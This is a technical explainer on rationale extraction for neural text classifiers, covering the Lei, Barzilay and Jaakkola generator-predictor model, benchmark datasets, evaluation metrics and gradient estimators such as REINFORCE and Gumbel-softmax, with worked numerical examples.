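# Rationale extraction for text classifiers: selecting a few words that suffice for the prediction, without labelled rationales

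## What rationale extraction is and why it needs no labelled rationales

Rationale extraction is a way to build a text classifier that shows which words it based its prediction on. The system selects a few words from a text and predicts the label from those words alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) proposed the method in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* for neural networks, which classify text accurately but are hard to inspect. They had in mind uses such as medicine, where someone has to check the basis of a prediction before acting on it.

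Their opening example is a beer review from the website BeerAdvocate, where users score each beer for appearance, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and taste, and add an overall score. The reviewer gave five stars for appearance and four for smell. In about sixty words, the reviewer doubts whether the beer is true to style but calls it delicious, then describes "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", and ends with an aroma of "caramel and happiness". Anyone asked to justify the five stars for appearance would point to the phrase about color, and the aim is to build a classifier that does the same.

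The phrase is the *rationale*, the words that the system selects and bases its prediction on. The system has two neural networks. The *generator* reads the whole review and outputs a *mask*, a sequence with a one for each selected word and a zero for every other word. The *predictor* receives only the selected words and predicts the appearance rating from them. The unselected words are the *complement*. Here the mask has six ones and some 55 zeros, so the *selection rate*, the share of words selected, is about 10%. In symbols, if X is the text and M the mask, the rationale is Z = M ⊙ X, where ⊙ multiplies each word's vector by that word's zero or one, so the predictor receives a row of zeros for each unselected word.

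The two networks' names vary between papers. Lei and colleagues call the predictor the "encoder", while *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for rationales, uses that name for the generator. The design has changed little. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) and *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) both still start from these two networks and a binary mask. *Learn from A Rationalist* trains the generator towards a selection rate fixed in advance.

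### Learning from the ratings alone

Lei and colleagues call the selection of words "entirely unsupervised" because the training data don't mark which words belong in the rationale, such as "ruby" but not "delicious". The system does train on labels, since every review comes with ratings that the predictor learns to match. Researchers use human marks on the words only afterwards, to test how good the selections are.

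The generator can learn without labelled rationales because the predictor's error indirectly measures how good the selection is. The phrase "caramel and happiness" carries little information about how a beer looks, so if the generator selects such phrases over many reviews, the predictor will have a large error on the appearance rating. Phrases about colour and foam reduce the error, so training moves the generator towards them. Selecting the whole review would reduce it too, so the training objective also penalises every selected word and every break between selected and unselected words. The label determines which words the generator learns to select, so the same system trained on smell ratings should select the caramel phrase from the same review.

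Earlier work did the opposite, using marks on words as an input to training. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted a more accurate classifier from fewer examples. One of them highlighted the phrases that supported the verdict in each of 1,800 movie reviews, an average of eight to nine per review. They made "contrast" copies of each review, each with one highlighted phrase deleted, and required their classifier, a support vector machine, to be more confident about the original than about the copies by a set margin. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

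Highlighting rationale phrases roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four people whom Zaidan and colleagues timed. People also disagree about what to highlight. Two paid students worked from the same guidelines, but one marked about five phrases per review and the other about ten, and only 42% of the second student's phrases overlapped with anything the first had marked. A system that learns from such marks therefore partly learns one person's habits. Ratings already exist by the million because reviewers leave them for their own reasons, and this is the practical case for doing without marked words. That case is weaker where labels are scarce. Researchers still train on human rationales, and *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) treats when they help as an open question.

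### Three ways to highlight words

Many methods highlight some of the words in a text. Their outputs look alike, but the methods differ in how the highlighted words relate to the prediction.

The most common approach, called *post-hoc*, explains a classifier after it has been trained. A simple version deletes one word at a time and records how far the classifier's score for its chosen label falls. Gradient methods compute how strongly the score would react to a small change in each word's vector. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) runs the classifier on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple, readable model to the results, which approximates the classifier on similar texts. Such techniques work on a wide range of models without retraining or modifying them (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). But the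 classifier used the entire text, so the highlights are only an estimate of what mattered, and estimates can differ a good deal between methods. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) shows three post-hoc methods applied to one hostile film review. One of them picked out "bad", "sucks" and "hate", and the other two largely missed them.

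Attention provides highlights from inside the model. Many networks compute a weight for each position in the text, with the weights adding up to one, and base the prediction on the weighted average of the internal representations at those positions. A large weight on a word doesn't necessarily mean that the word was a reason for the prediction, partly because the representation at "color" already contains information from the words around it. Sun and colleagues review the dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions. In some experiments, researchers reassigned the weights at random and found the predictions largely unchanged. Critics replied that such tests changed the weights in isolation from the rest of the model. The review leaves the matter undecided, but DeYoung and colleagues conclude that attention weights do not in general explain predictions faithfully.

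In rationale extraction, the predictor receives only the selected words. If "delicious" was not selected, we know without any estimate that the predictor did not use it. This is a real advantage, and DeYoung and colleagues regard such rationales as faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise against assuming in advance that any method is faithful. They argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as a post-hoc explanation. Their caution applies here because the guarantee covers only the predictor. The generator has access to the whole review, and nothing in the output shows why it selected those six words. The method also requires training a new pair of networks, so it cannot explain a classifier that is already in use.

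### What makes a rationale good

A rationale is *sufficient* if it alone predicts the label as well as the whole text does, and *comprehensive* if little evidence for the label remains in the complement, which is the text with the rationale removed. DeYoung and colleagues measure both properties using the probability that a classifier gives its predicted label on the full text. The sufficiency score is that probability minus the label's probability on the rationale alone, so a score near zero is good. The comprehensiveness score is the full-text probability minus the label's probability on the complement, so a large score is good. If a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on the full review, 0.85 on the rationale and 0.40 on the complement, the sufficiency score is 0.05 and the comprehensiveness score is 0.50.

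A rationale can be sufficient even when the complement, the text left out of it, also contains evidence for the prediction. The ruby red-amber phrase may well suffice for the appearance rating, yet the complement still contains "a relatively brilliant finish", which also praises the beer's appearance. The objective used by Lei and colleagues favours short, sufficient rationales but does not constrain the complement.

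The remaining two terms apply to explanations of any kind. Jacovi and Goldberg define *faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and *plausibility* as how convincing it is to people. They insist on the difference because of cases such as a judge being shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing explanation that misrepresents the model's reasoning leaves the judge worse off than one that looks odd.

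The most plausible highlights are not always the words a classifier depends on most. DeYoung and colleagues applied several highlighting methods to the same classifier of movie reviews. Attention weights gave more plausible highlights than LIME, agreeing better with human marks (0.42 against 0.28, where random scores reached 0.26). But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.13 for attention, so LIME came closer to identifying what the classifier depended on.

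Three measures compare the selected words with the words people marked. *Precision* is the share of the selected words that people also marked. *Recall* is the share of the marked words that the system selected. *F1* combines them as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and is high only when both are. Suppose a person marks the six words of the colour phrase and the generator selects four words: "ruby", "red-amber", "color" and "delicious". The person marked three of those four, so precision is 75%. The system found three of the six marked words, so recall is 50%, and F1 is 60%. Both precision and recall depend on how complete the marking is. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators that they need not mark every relevant phrase, so a system may lose precision for selecting a good reason that the annotator skipped.

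F1 also indicates how much a system loses by learning without marked words. DeYoung and colleagues trained the method of Lei and colleagues with and without human rationales. On e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other, F1 was 0.69 with the marks and 0.38 without. On movie reviews, the version without marks did slightly better, scoring 0.32 against 0.29. On three further datasets, covering fact-checking, reading comprehension and commonsense questions, the version without marks scored zero. DeYoung and colleagues attributed the failure on two of these to the training procedure. Classification scores hardly differed between the versions on all five datasets. So a classifier can work without human marks, and sometimes good rationales don't need them either, but accurate labels do not show that the selected words are those a person would choose.

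### The beer and hotel reviews

Most experiments on rationale extraction use two collections of reviews. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, gathered the beer data, which contains 1,586,259 BeerAdvocate reviews by some 33,000 users, each with the five ratings. They also wanted to know which aspect each sentence discusses. Their first attempt, with crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, failed because the workers matched the researchers' own labels only about 30% of the time, a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then hired two people who could answer simple questions about beer. Both labelled the same 1,000 reviews (9,245 sentences), and their kappa was 0.93.

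Those labelled reviews became the test set for rationales. Because ratings of different aspects tend to move together, Lei and colleagues trained on chosen subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They counted a selected word as correct if it was in a sentence about the right aspect. For appearance, their best version reached 96.3% precision while selecting 14% of the words. An attention model selecting about the same share reached 80.6%, and a support vector machine reached 38.3%. For palate, their model reached 80.2% and the attention model 65.3%.

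This test is lenient because any word in the appearance sentence counts, even "with" and "of". A high score shows that the generator found the right topic, but it may not have found the reason for the rating. Recall would mean little here, because a good rationale is much shorter than the sentence around it. Precision became the main figure usually reported, and *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) still describes it as the key metric in the field.

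The hotel data have finer annotations, which mark individual words. In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018), Bao, Chang and colleagues used reviews from the travel site TripAdvisor with separate ratings for location, cleanliness and service. They labelled ratings above three stars as positive and those below three as negative. (For beer, they turned a regression task into classification by labelling rescaled ratings of at least 0.6 as positive and at most 0.4 as negative.) Five students highlighted words in 200 hotel reviews per aspect, half of them positive. Their instructions repeated Lei and colleagues' criteria that a rationale be short and coherent, yet sufficient for the label. The students marked 13 to 18 words in reviews of about 150 words, or roughly 9% to 11%.

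Bao and colleagues collected these marks to train classifiers when labels are few. A classifier trained without the marks needed between 800 and 3,100 labelled hotel reviews to match what their method achieved with 200 marked ones, though their method also used labelled beer reviews. Later work on rationale extraction used the hotel marks only for testing. Because the hotel marks pick out words rather than whole sentences, recall and F1 are informative on the hotel reviews but not on the original beer annotations.

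## The two networks and the cost they share

The review with the "ruby red-amber color" shows how the 2016 model works. Take a system trained on appearance ratings. The review enters the generator as a row of 61 word vectors, x₁ to x₆₁, where each vector is a list of numbers representing one word. A recurrent network goes through the row one word at a time and updates an internal state at each step, so its state at "color" reflects everything before that word. A second recurrent network does the same from the end of the review to the beginning. The generator joins the two states at position t into one vector, hₜ, and turns it into a selection probability:

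pₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights w and the offset b, which are the same at every position. The probability might be 0.9 at "ruby" and 0.02 at "caramel".

The generator then draws a mask at random from these probabilities, like tossing one weighted coin per word. Suppose the ones fall on the six words of the colour phrase. The predictor, another recurrent network, reads those six words and computes a rating from its final state e:

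ŷ = σ(v · e + c)

v and c are the predictor's own weights and offset. Five stars correspond to 1, so an output of 0.93 means a little over four and a half stars. Lei and colleagues describe the rationale as a shorter sequence containing only the selected words. *Learn from A Rationalist* and other later papers replace the unselected words with zeros, which preserves information about where the selected words stood in the review.

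The networks are small by current standards, with 200 numbers in each state and about a third of a million parameters in the generator. Their recurrent unit comes from the same group's earlier work. It can combine words that are not adjacent, such as "not" and "good" in "not that good" (Lei, 2017, *Interpretable Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*).

### Independent and recurrent selection

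In the simpler version of the generator, the probability of a whole mask M = (m₁, …, m_L) for a text X of L words is a product of separate terms:

p(M | X) = p(m₁ | X) × p(m₂ | X) × … × p(m_L | X)

Each term depends on the whole text but not on which other words the generator has selected, which makes it hard to select whole phrases. If "red-amber" and "color" each have a probability of 0.5, the generator selects both a quarter of the time, neither a quarter of the time, and only one of them half the time.

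The recurrent version goes from left to right and makes each choice depend on the earlier ones:

p(M | X) = ∏ₜ p(mₜ | X, m₁, …, mₜ₋₁)

It does this with an extra state sₜ, which a small recurrent network updates from hₜ, the latest choice mₜ and the previous state sₜ₋₁. The selection probability at position t is then σ(w · [hₜ; sₜ₋₁] + b), where the brackets join two vectors into one. This generator can raise the probability of "color" to 0.99 if it has selected "red-amber" and lower it to 0.01 if it hasn't. It then selects the whole phrase half the time and nothing the other half. It can also skip a second mention of something it has already selected.

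The advantage disappears as the probabilities approach 0 or 1. A generator that chooses each word independently can produce any particular mask, including an unbroken phrase, by giving the selected words probabilities near 1 and the rest probabilities near 0.

### The cost of a mask

Lei and colleagues score each mask with a single number:

cost(M, X, y) = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σₜ mₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|

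The first term is the squared error between the predicted rating ŷ and the reviewer's rating y, summed over aspects when the system predicts several. The second term adds λ₁ for every selected word, and the third adds λ₂ for every switch between selected and unselected words. On the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and λ₂ to twice λ₁. The table applies λ₁ = 0.0003 to three possible masks for the ruby review, whose true rating is 1. The predictions are invented for illustration.

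| Selected words | Prediction | Squared error | Penalties | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour phrase (6 words) | 0.93 | 0.0049 | 0.0030 | 0.0079 |
| "caramel and happiness" (3 words) | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.0021 | 0.0421 |
| Whole review (61 words) | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0183 | 0.0208 |

The whole review gives the best prediction, but its length makes it more expensive than the colour phrase.

Because the generator draws masks at random, training minimises the expected cost, which weights the cost of each mask by its probability:

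Σ_M p(M | X) · cost(M, X, y)

Training adds this up over all reviews and adjusts both networks to reduce the total. The generator affects it through the probabilities p(M | X), and the predictor affects it through ŷ. Each mask has its own squared error, so a bad mask raises the total even if the predictions average out to the right rating. A weighted average can't be lower than its smallest member, so for a fixed predictor, the best generator puts all its probability on the mask with the lowest cost. Both the independent and the recurrent versions can do this.

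The sum has one term for every possible mask, and a text of L words has 2^L masks. For 61 words that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take some 73 years at a billion masks per second. The average beer review has 145 words and about 4 × 10⁴³ masks. The penalties alone would be manageable, since with independent selection, for example, the expected number of selected words is the sum of the probabilities pₜ. The squared error is the obstacle because a recurrent predictor's output is not a sum of separate contributions from each word, so every mask needs its own run of the predictor. Lei and colleagues note that stricter assumptions about the two networks might make the sum feasible, but they keep the networks general and estimate the gradient from a few sampled masks.

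### Matching the label or matching a full-text model

Lei and colleagues say that a rationale should suffice for "nearly the same prediction" as the original text. But their cost compares the rationale's prediction with the reviewer's rating, not with a prediction from the full text. No predictor that reads the full text takes part in the joint training. Those in their experiments are separate networks, trained to provide a benchmark.

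A predictor given only the rationale can be as accurate as a full-text model and still make different predictions. Suppose the true rating is 0.8, the full-text model predicts 0.7 and the predictor predicts 0.9. Both have a squared error of 0.01, but their predictions differ by 0.2, which is a full star.

In an ideal case the difference would not matter. Let μ(X) be the average rating of all reviews with the text X, which is the best prediction anyone could make from the full text under squared error. Averaged over all reviews,

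E[(ŷ − y)²] = E[(ŷ − μ(X))²] + E[(y − μ(X))²]

The last term does not depend on either network, so training on the ratings also brings ŷ as close as possible to the best full-text prediction, at least with unlimited data. But an actual full-text model has faults. For example, one might have wrongly learned to lower the appearance rating whenever a review mentions a can. Training a rationale extractor on the true ratings does not encourage it to select "can", so its rationales would not reveal the fault.

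The rationales therefore describe a relation between texts and labels, as learned by this particular pair of networks. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) call the approach "data-centric" and say that it does not aim to explain the output of a specific model. This claim is narrower than the 2016 wording suggests, but I think it fits the cost that Lei and colleagues minimise.

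Explaining an existing classifier requires a different training target. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) replace the true label with the probabilities the classifier gives each class. They train a selector together with a second network that learns to reproduce those probabilities from a fixed number of selected words. Training needs only texts and the classifier's outputs, not labels. But the classifier still reads the whole text, so there is no longer a guarantee that the unselected words played no part in its prediction.

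*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) adds a classifier that reads the full text and gives its predicted label to the generator as an extra input. The predictor still trains on the true label. In a two-class version of the appearance task, with 10% of the words selected, this raised accuracy from 82.05% to 87.10%, close to the 87.59% that a classifier reached on full reviews. However, precision against the human annotations fell from 86.14% to 68.37%. The generator can pass the label on through its pattern of selections, even if the selected words don't justify that label.

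### The mutual information objective

Most later work sorts the ratings into positive and negative and replaces the squared error with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the true label. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, write the underlying aim as

maximise I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

subject to limits on how many words the mask selects and how scattered they are. Y is the label and Z the rationale. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the label is before anyone reads the rationale, and H(Y | Z) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference, I(Y; Z), is the *mutual information*. If half the reviews are positive, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the rationale always settles the label with 90% certainty, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

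The connection with training comes from splitting the average cross-entropy into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(Y | Z) + D

D measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true frequencies of the labels given the rationale. It is never negative and is zero only if the two agree. When D is zero, the cross-entropy equals H(Y | Z), so minimising it is equivalent to maximising the mutual information between Y and Z, since H(Y) depends only on the data. This equivalence requires a predictor that has enough capacity, as Chang and colleagues note, and is trained to the optimum for the current rationales, as Liu and colleagues add.

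Joint training meets the second condition only approximately, because the rationales change while the predictor is still learning to use them. Suppose one phrase indicates a positive label with 90% certainty, but the predictor gives that label a probability of only 0.7. The average cross-entropy is then 0.64 bits. If a second phrase indicates the label with 85% certainty and the predictor correctly gives it a probability of 0.85, the average cross-entropy is 0.61 bits. The second phrase therefore has the lower cost, although the first is more informative.

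*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses the same reasoning to define sufficiency as p(Y | Z) = p(Y | X), meaning that the label Y is as probable given the rationale Z as it is given the full text X. It proves that such a rationale minimises the prediction loss if the predictor is powerful enough. These are again probabilities in the data, not the outputs of a full-text model.

The notation can hide this difference. Chang and colleagues call Y the "model output" in their introduction, although their own system trains on the datasets' labels. For Chen and colleagues, Y is the output of the model they want to explain. Both maximise I(Y; Z) or its equivalent, so a reader has to check what Y stands for to know what the selected words explain. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) also separates the two cases for regression, where it finds that linking squared error to mutual information requires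 the extra assumption that the quantity being predicted follows a Gaussian distribution. The restatement therefore does not automatically cover the original beer experiments, which predicted ratings on a scale.

Mutual information also gives the generator little incentive to complete a rationale. Liu and colleagues use the example of a food review containing "The food is very delicious" and "and I like it very much". Either phrase almost determines the label, so adding the other hardly increases the mutual information. They tested this on beer reviews by replacing some of the words in passages that people had marked with random words from elsewhere in the same review. Once more than about 60% of the marked words were present, adding more improved the predictor's loss and accuracy more slowly.

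Their remedy is to train the generator to maximise the length of the predictor's vector for the rationale. They reason that inputs a network has learned to use produce longer vectors. The predictor keeps its cross-entropy loss. F1 rose from 66.5% to 72.7% for beer appearance, but only from 46.8% to 48.6% for hotel service.

### Results on the beer reviews

Lei and colleagues first checked how well a network could predict ratings from full reviews. Trained on 260,000 reviews, it had a mean squared error of 0.0087, or a typical error of about half a star. A support vector machine using single words and word pairs reached 0.0100 when trained on all 1.58 million reviews. The generator and predictor, trained jointly on all aspects, came close to the full-text network's error while selecting only a small share of the words. This is good evidence that the rationales carry most of the information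 about the ratings. However, the comparison uses average errors, so it does not show that the two systems made the same prediction for each review.

For the main test, they trained on the decorrelated subset for each aspect. The full precision figures also cover smell and the independent generator.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
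| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Generator, independent | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Generator, recurrent | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

All methods selected 7% of the words for smell and palate and 13% for appearance, except the recurrent generator, which selected 14% for appearance. Lei and colleagues used the cost on held-out reviews to decide when to stop training, without using the sentence annotations.

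A selected word counts as correct if it is in a sentence about the right aspect, so high precision is easier to reach when those sentences make up more of the review. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, the annotated appearance sentences make up about 18% of a review, so random selection would reach about 18% precision. The recurrent generator selects 14% of the text with 96.3% precision, so its correct selections make up 13.5% of the text, or roughly three quarters of the words in those sentences.

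The advantage over attention holds across the selection rates Lei reports for appearance. Attention's precision fell from 89.1% with 1% of the words selected to 71.6% with 17%, while both generators stayed above 91% at every rate reported, up to 16%. The ranking of the two generators is less certain, since the independent one was slightly ahead at 16%, with 92.9% against 91.2%.

In the learning curves for smell, both versions selected poor rationales in the first passes through the data and reached high precision after a few more. The recurrent generator generally learned faster, but the two ended with similar precision. One would expect this if the choices become nearly certain by the end of training, because selecting each word independently is then no longer a handicap.

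Later reruns of the method scored lower than the original 96.3%. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* obtained 90.1% precision for appearance when predicting ratings and selecting 10% of the words, and 86.14% when predicting only positive or negative. It attributes the difference to the finer feedback that ratings provide. Liu and colleagues, also using two classes, report 75.0% for appearance at a selection rate of 14.7%, averaged over five runs. They also quote 40.0% at a rate of 10% when BERT, a much larger pretrained language model, replaces the small recurrent networks. The training data and networks differ between these studies, so the decline has no single explanation, but the method should not be expected to reach 96.3% in general.

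### Finding similar questions

The second experiment used AskUbuntu, a forum for questions about the Ubuntu operating system. Each question has a short title and a longer body, often full of irrelevant detail. The generator selected words from a question's text, and the predictor turned them into a vector. Training moved the vectors of questions that users had marked as similar closer to each other than to the vectors of random questions. The training target again came from human labels, not from the output of a full-text model.

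For each test question, the system ranked 20 candidates by similarity. Lei and colleagues scored the rankings by *mean average precision* (MAP), which is 100% if every relevant candidate comes before every irrelevant one. They expected the title to give an upper bound, since it already summarizes the question.

| Text used | Share of words | MAP, development set | MAP, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
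| Title | 10.1% | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| Body | 89.9% | 54.2% | 53.0% |
| Rationale, independent | 9.7% | 55.7% | 53.6% |
| Rationale, independent | 19.7% | 56.3% | 52.6% |
| Rationale, recurrent | 11.6% | 56.1% | 54.6% |
| Rationale, recurrent | 32.8% | 56.5% | 55.6% |

Lei and colleagues conclude that rationales perform almost as well as titles and better than the full body. The first claim rests on the development set, where the best rationale equals the title at 56.5%, but on the test set it is 4.4 points behind. The second claim holds for the recurrent generator, but the independent generator's run with the best development score did slightly worse than the body on the test set. Lei's thesis lists the test results of 41 runs with different settings, and only 11 beat the body's 53.0%.

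The selected words were often sensible. For example, some rationales contained error messages, which rarely appear in titles but are very useful for finding someone with the same problem.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reran the method on the question bodies and found that MAP fell from 51.55% with the full body to 43.64% with rationales containing 20% of the words. Unlike the original, it treated the task as classifying pairs of questions and left out a preliminary step in which the network learns to predict a question's title from its body. A title is close to being a rationale for the body, so predicting it could have taught the original system something about which words to select before it was trained to select them.

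## Training through yes-or-no choices of words

Both networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This works for the predictor but fails for the generator, because each mask value is either 0 or 1 and a small change in the generator's weights almost never changes it.

Suppose the generator gives "ruby" a selection probability p of 0.6. To draw the mask value m, the program picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and sets m to 1 if u is below p. If u is 0.3, m is 1, and raising p to 0.61 leaves it at 1. The chain rule writes the gradient for a generator weight w as a product:

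∂cost/∂w = ∂cost/∂m × ∂m/∂p × ∂p/∂w

The middle factor is zero except at u = p, where m jumps and its slope is undefined. The product is therefore zero, however much "ruby" helped the predictor.

The average loss over many draws changes smoothly with p, because a higher p makes masks with "ruby" more frequent. In 2016, Lei and colleagues trained their model by estimating the slope of that average from sampled masks. Most later work instead replaces the yes-or-no choice with a calculation that has a slope.

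### REINFORCE

Let θ stand for the generator's weights. The cost of a given mask does not depend on θ, since the generator only affects how often each mask comes up. The gradient of the expected cost is therefore

Σ_M cost(M) · ∂p(M | X)/∂θ

This sum still runs over every possible mask, and its terms are not weighted by probabilities, so sampling cannot estimate it directly. But the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, which allows us to rewrite the sum as

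Σ_M p(M | X) · cost(M) · ∂log p(M | X)/∂θ

This gradient is an average over masks drawn from the generator, so training can estimate it by drawing a few masks, multiplying each one's cost by the derivative of its log-probability, and averaging the results. This method is called the *score-function estimator*, or REINFORCE, after an algorithm Williams published in 1992. It is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over all possible draws is the true gradient. It uses the cost of each mask without differentiating through the mask. The predictor learns from the same sampled masks by ordinary backpropagation.

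The difficulty is noise, as a two-word example shows. Suppose the generator selects "ruby" with probability 0.6 and, independently, "caramel" with probability 0.5, and the label is the appearance rating. The losses below are invented and include the penalties.

| Selected words | Probability | Cost | Estimate for "ruby" | Estimate after subtracting 0.192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.233 | −0.087 |
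| "ruby" only | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.167 | −0.153 |
| "caramel" only | 0.2 | 0.35 | −0.875 | −0.395 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.625 | −0.145 |

The average loss is 0.12 when "ruby" is selected and 0.30 when it is not, so the exact gradient with respect to the probability of selecting "ruby" is 0.12 − 0.30 = −0.18. Training moves against the gradient, so it should raise that probability.

The fourth column shows the REINFORCE gradient estimate from a single mask. The derivative of the log-probability is 1/0.6 if the mask includes "ruby" and −1/0.4 if it doesn't. Because every loss is positive, every mask that includes "ruby" gives a positive estimate and lowers the word's probability, even the mask with the lowest loss. This happens in 60% of draws. The average is still −0.18, which raises the word's probability, but only because the negative estimates from the other 40% are larger in magnitude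 on average.

The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline* from the cost. With the mean cost, 0.192, as the baseline, all four estimates have the right sign (last column). Their average remains −0.18, because the derivative of the log-probability averages to zero, so subtracting a constant multiple of it doesn't change the average. The standard deviation falls from 0.47 to 0.11.

The baseline improves the gradient estimate for "caramel" much less. The exact gradient is 0.064, so training should lower the word's probability. But the mask with both words has a below-average loss because it includes "ruby", so when that mask is drawn, REINFORCE raises the probability of both words. Even with the baseline, half of all draws raise the probability of "caramel". The estimates have a standard deviation of 0.18, nearly three times the gradient, and averaging over about 31 masks would bring the typical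 error down to half the gradient.

A full review has far more than two words, and each mask gives a single loss for all of them. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that the estimator's variance grows in proportion to the number of variables. They also describe better baselines, such as a running average of recent losses combined with a small network that predicts the loss from the input. Lei and colleagues mention variance reduction only as a possible improvement.

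Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, found REINFORCE "quite unstable" and dropped it. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, measured the instability by rebuilding the 2016 method on BERT and training it with five random seeds. When the method selected an unbroken 20% of each short film-review sentence, the F1 score for the predicted labels ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 across seeds, while a classifier that read the full sentences stayed between 0.89 and 0.90. On news topics, the same method ranged only from 0.85 to 0.89, so the instability depends on the data.

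### Gumbel-softmax

The alternative starts by moving the randomness out of the generator. Take a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute g = −log(−log u), which statisticians call a Gumbel sample. Draw two of these, g₁ for selecting the word and g₀ for leaving it out, and select the word if

log p + g₁ > log(1 − p) + g₀

This comparison selects the word with probability exactly p. The generator's output now appears in an ordinary formula, with the noise as a separate input. The comparison still has no slope, so Jang and colleagues replace it with a softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into shares adding up to one. For a choice between two options, the share for "select" is

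s = σ((log(p/(1 − p)) + g₁ − g₀)/τ)

where σ is the same function as in the generator's selection probability. The *temperature* τ controls how close s comes to a hard choice. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) introduced the same distribution independently.

(Paranjape and colleagues print a shorter formula, with log p and a single Gumbel sample. Taken literally, it would put a word with p = 1 above one half only 63% of the time, so anyone implementing the method should use two samples.)

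The table gives s for "ruby", with p = 0.6, under two draws of the noise. The slope, s(1 − s)/τ, is the change in s per unit change in log(p/(1 − p)).

| Temperature | s if g₁ − g₀ = 0.5 | Slope | s if g₁ − g₀ = −0.4 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.545 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.712 | 0.205 | 0.501 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.514 | 2.5 |

At a temperature of 5, the slopes are steady, but s is far from both 0 and 1. At 0.1, the first draw gives an almost hard choice, but its slope is close to zero. The second draw is a near tie and has a slope about 2,000 times as large. A gradient built from such slopes is usually close to zero but occasionally very large. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the masks more accurate but the gradients noisier.

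Jang and colleagues recommend *annealing*, starting with a high temperature and lowering it during training. *Learn from A Rationalist*, which also uses the temperature to train a small extractor from a larger one, lowers it exponentially from 5 to 0.1, reaching about 0.7 halfway through. It is unclear how much annealing matters. Jang and colleagues kept the temperature at 1 throughout one of their experiments, and *The Concrete Distribution* did not find annealing important. Andriyash and colleagues found that the choice of temperature can matter a great deal, according to *What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?* (2024), which reviews their work.

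Soft values create a problem specific to rationale extraction, because the mask hides very little during training. If "caramel" has a mask value of 0.45, the predictor receives its word vector at 45% strength, and a network can easily learn to amplify a weak input. Paranjape and colleagues, who select whole sentences, train with soft values but at test time keep a fixed share of the sentences and remove the rest. Their predictor therefore makes its final predictions from a kind of input it did not train on.

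### The straight-through trick

Straight-through estimation keeps the hard mask when computing the prediction and uses a slope from elsewhere when computing the gradient. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) traces the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. In the basic version, training simply treats the slope of m with respect to p as 1. In the Gumbel version, it draws the noise, makes the hard choice m, and borrows the slope of the soft value s from the same draw:

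mask value = s + stopgrad(m − s)

The operator "stopgrad" leaves a number unchanged but makes training treat it as a constant. The expression therefore equals m, which is exactly 0 or 1, but has the slope of s. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the same technique outside language processing, to fit simulations of random reactions.

Unlike REINFORCE, this method gives each word its own signal. Backpropagation through the predictor estimates how the loss would change if each word became slightly stronger or weaker. In the two-word example, adding "caramel" raises the loss by 0.04 when the mask includes "ruby" and by 0.10 when it doesn't. If the loss changed linearly as a word was faded in, the basic version would get one of these two numbers from every mask. Both have the right sign, and their weighted average is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4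 × 0.10 = 0.064, the exact gradient.

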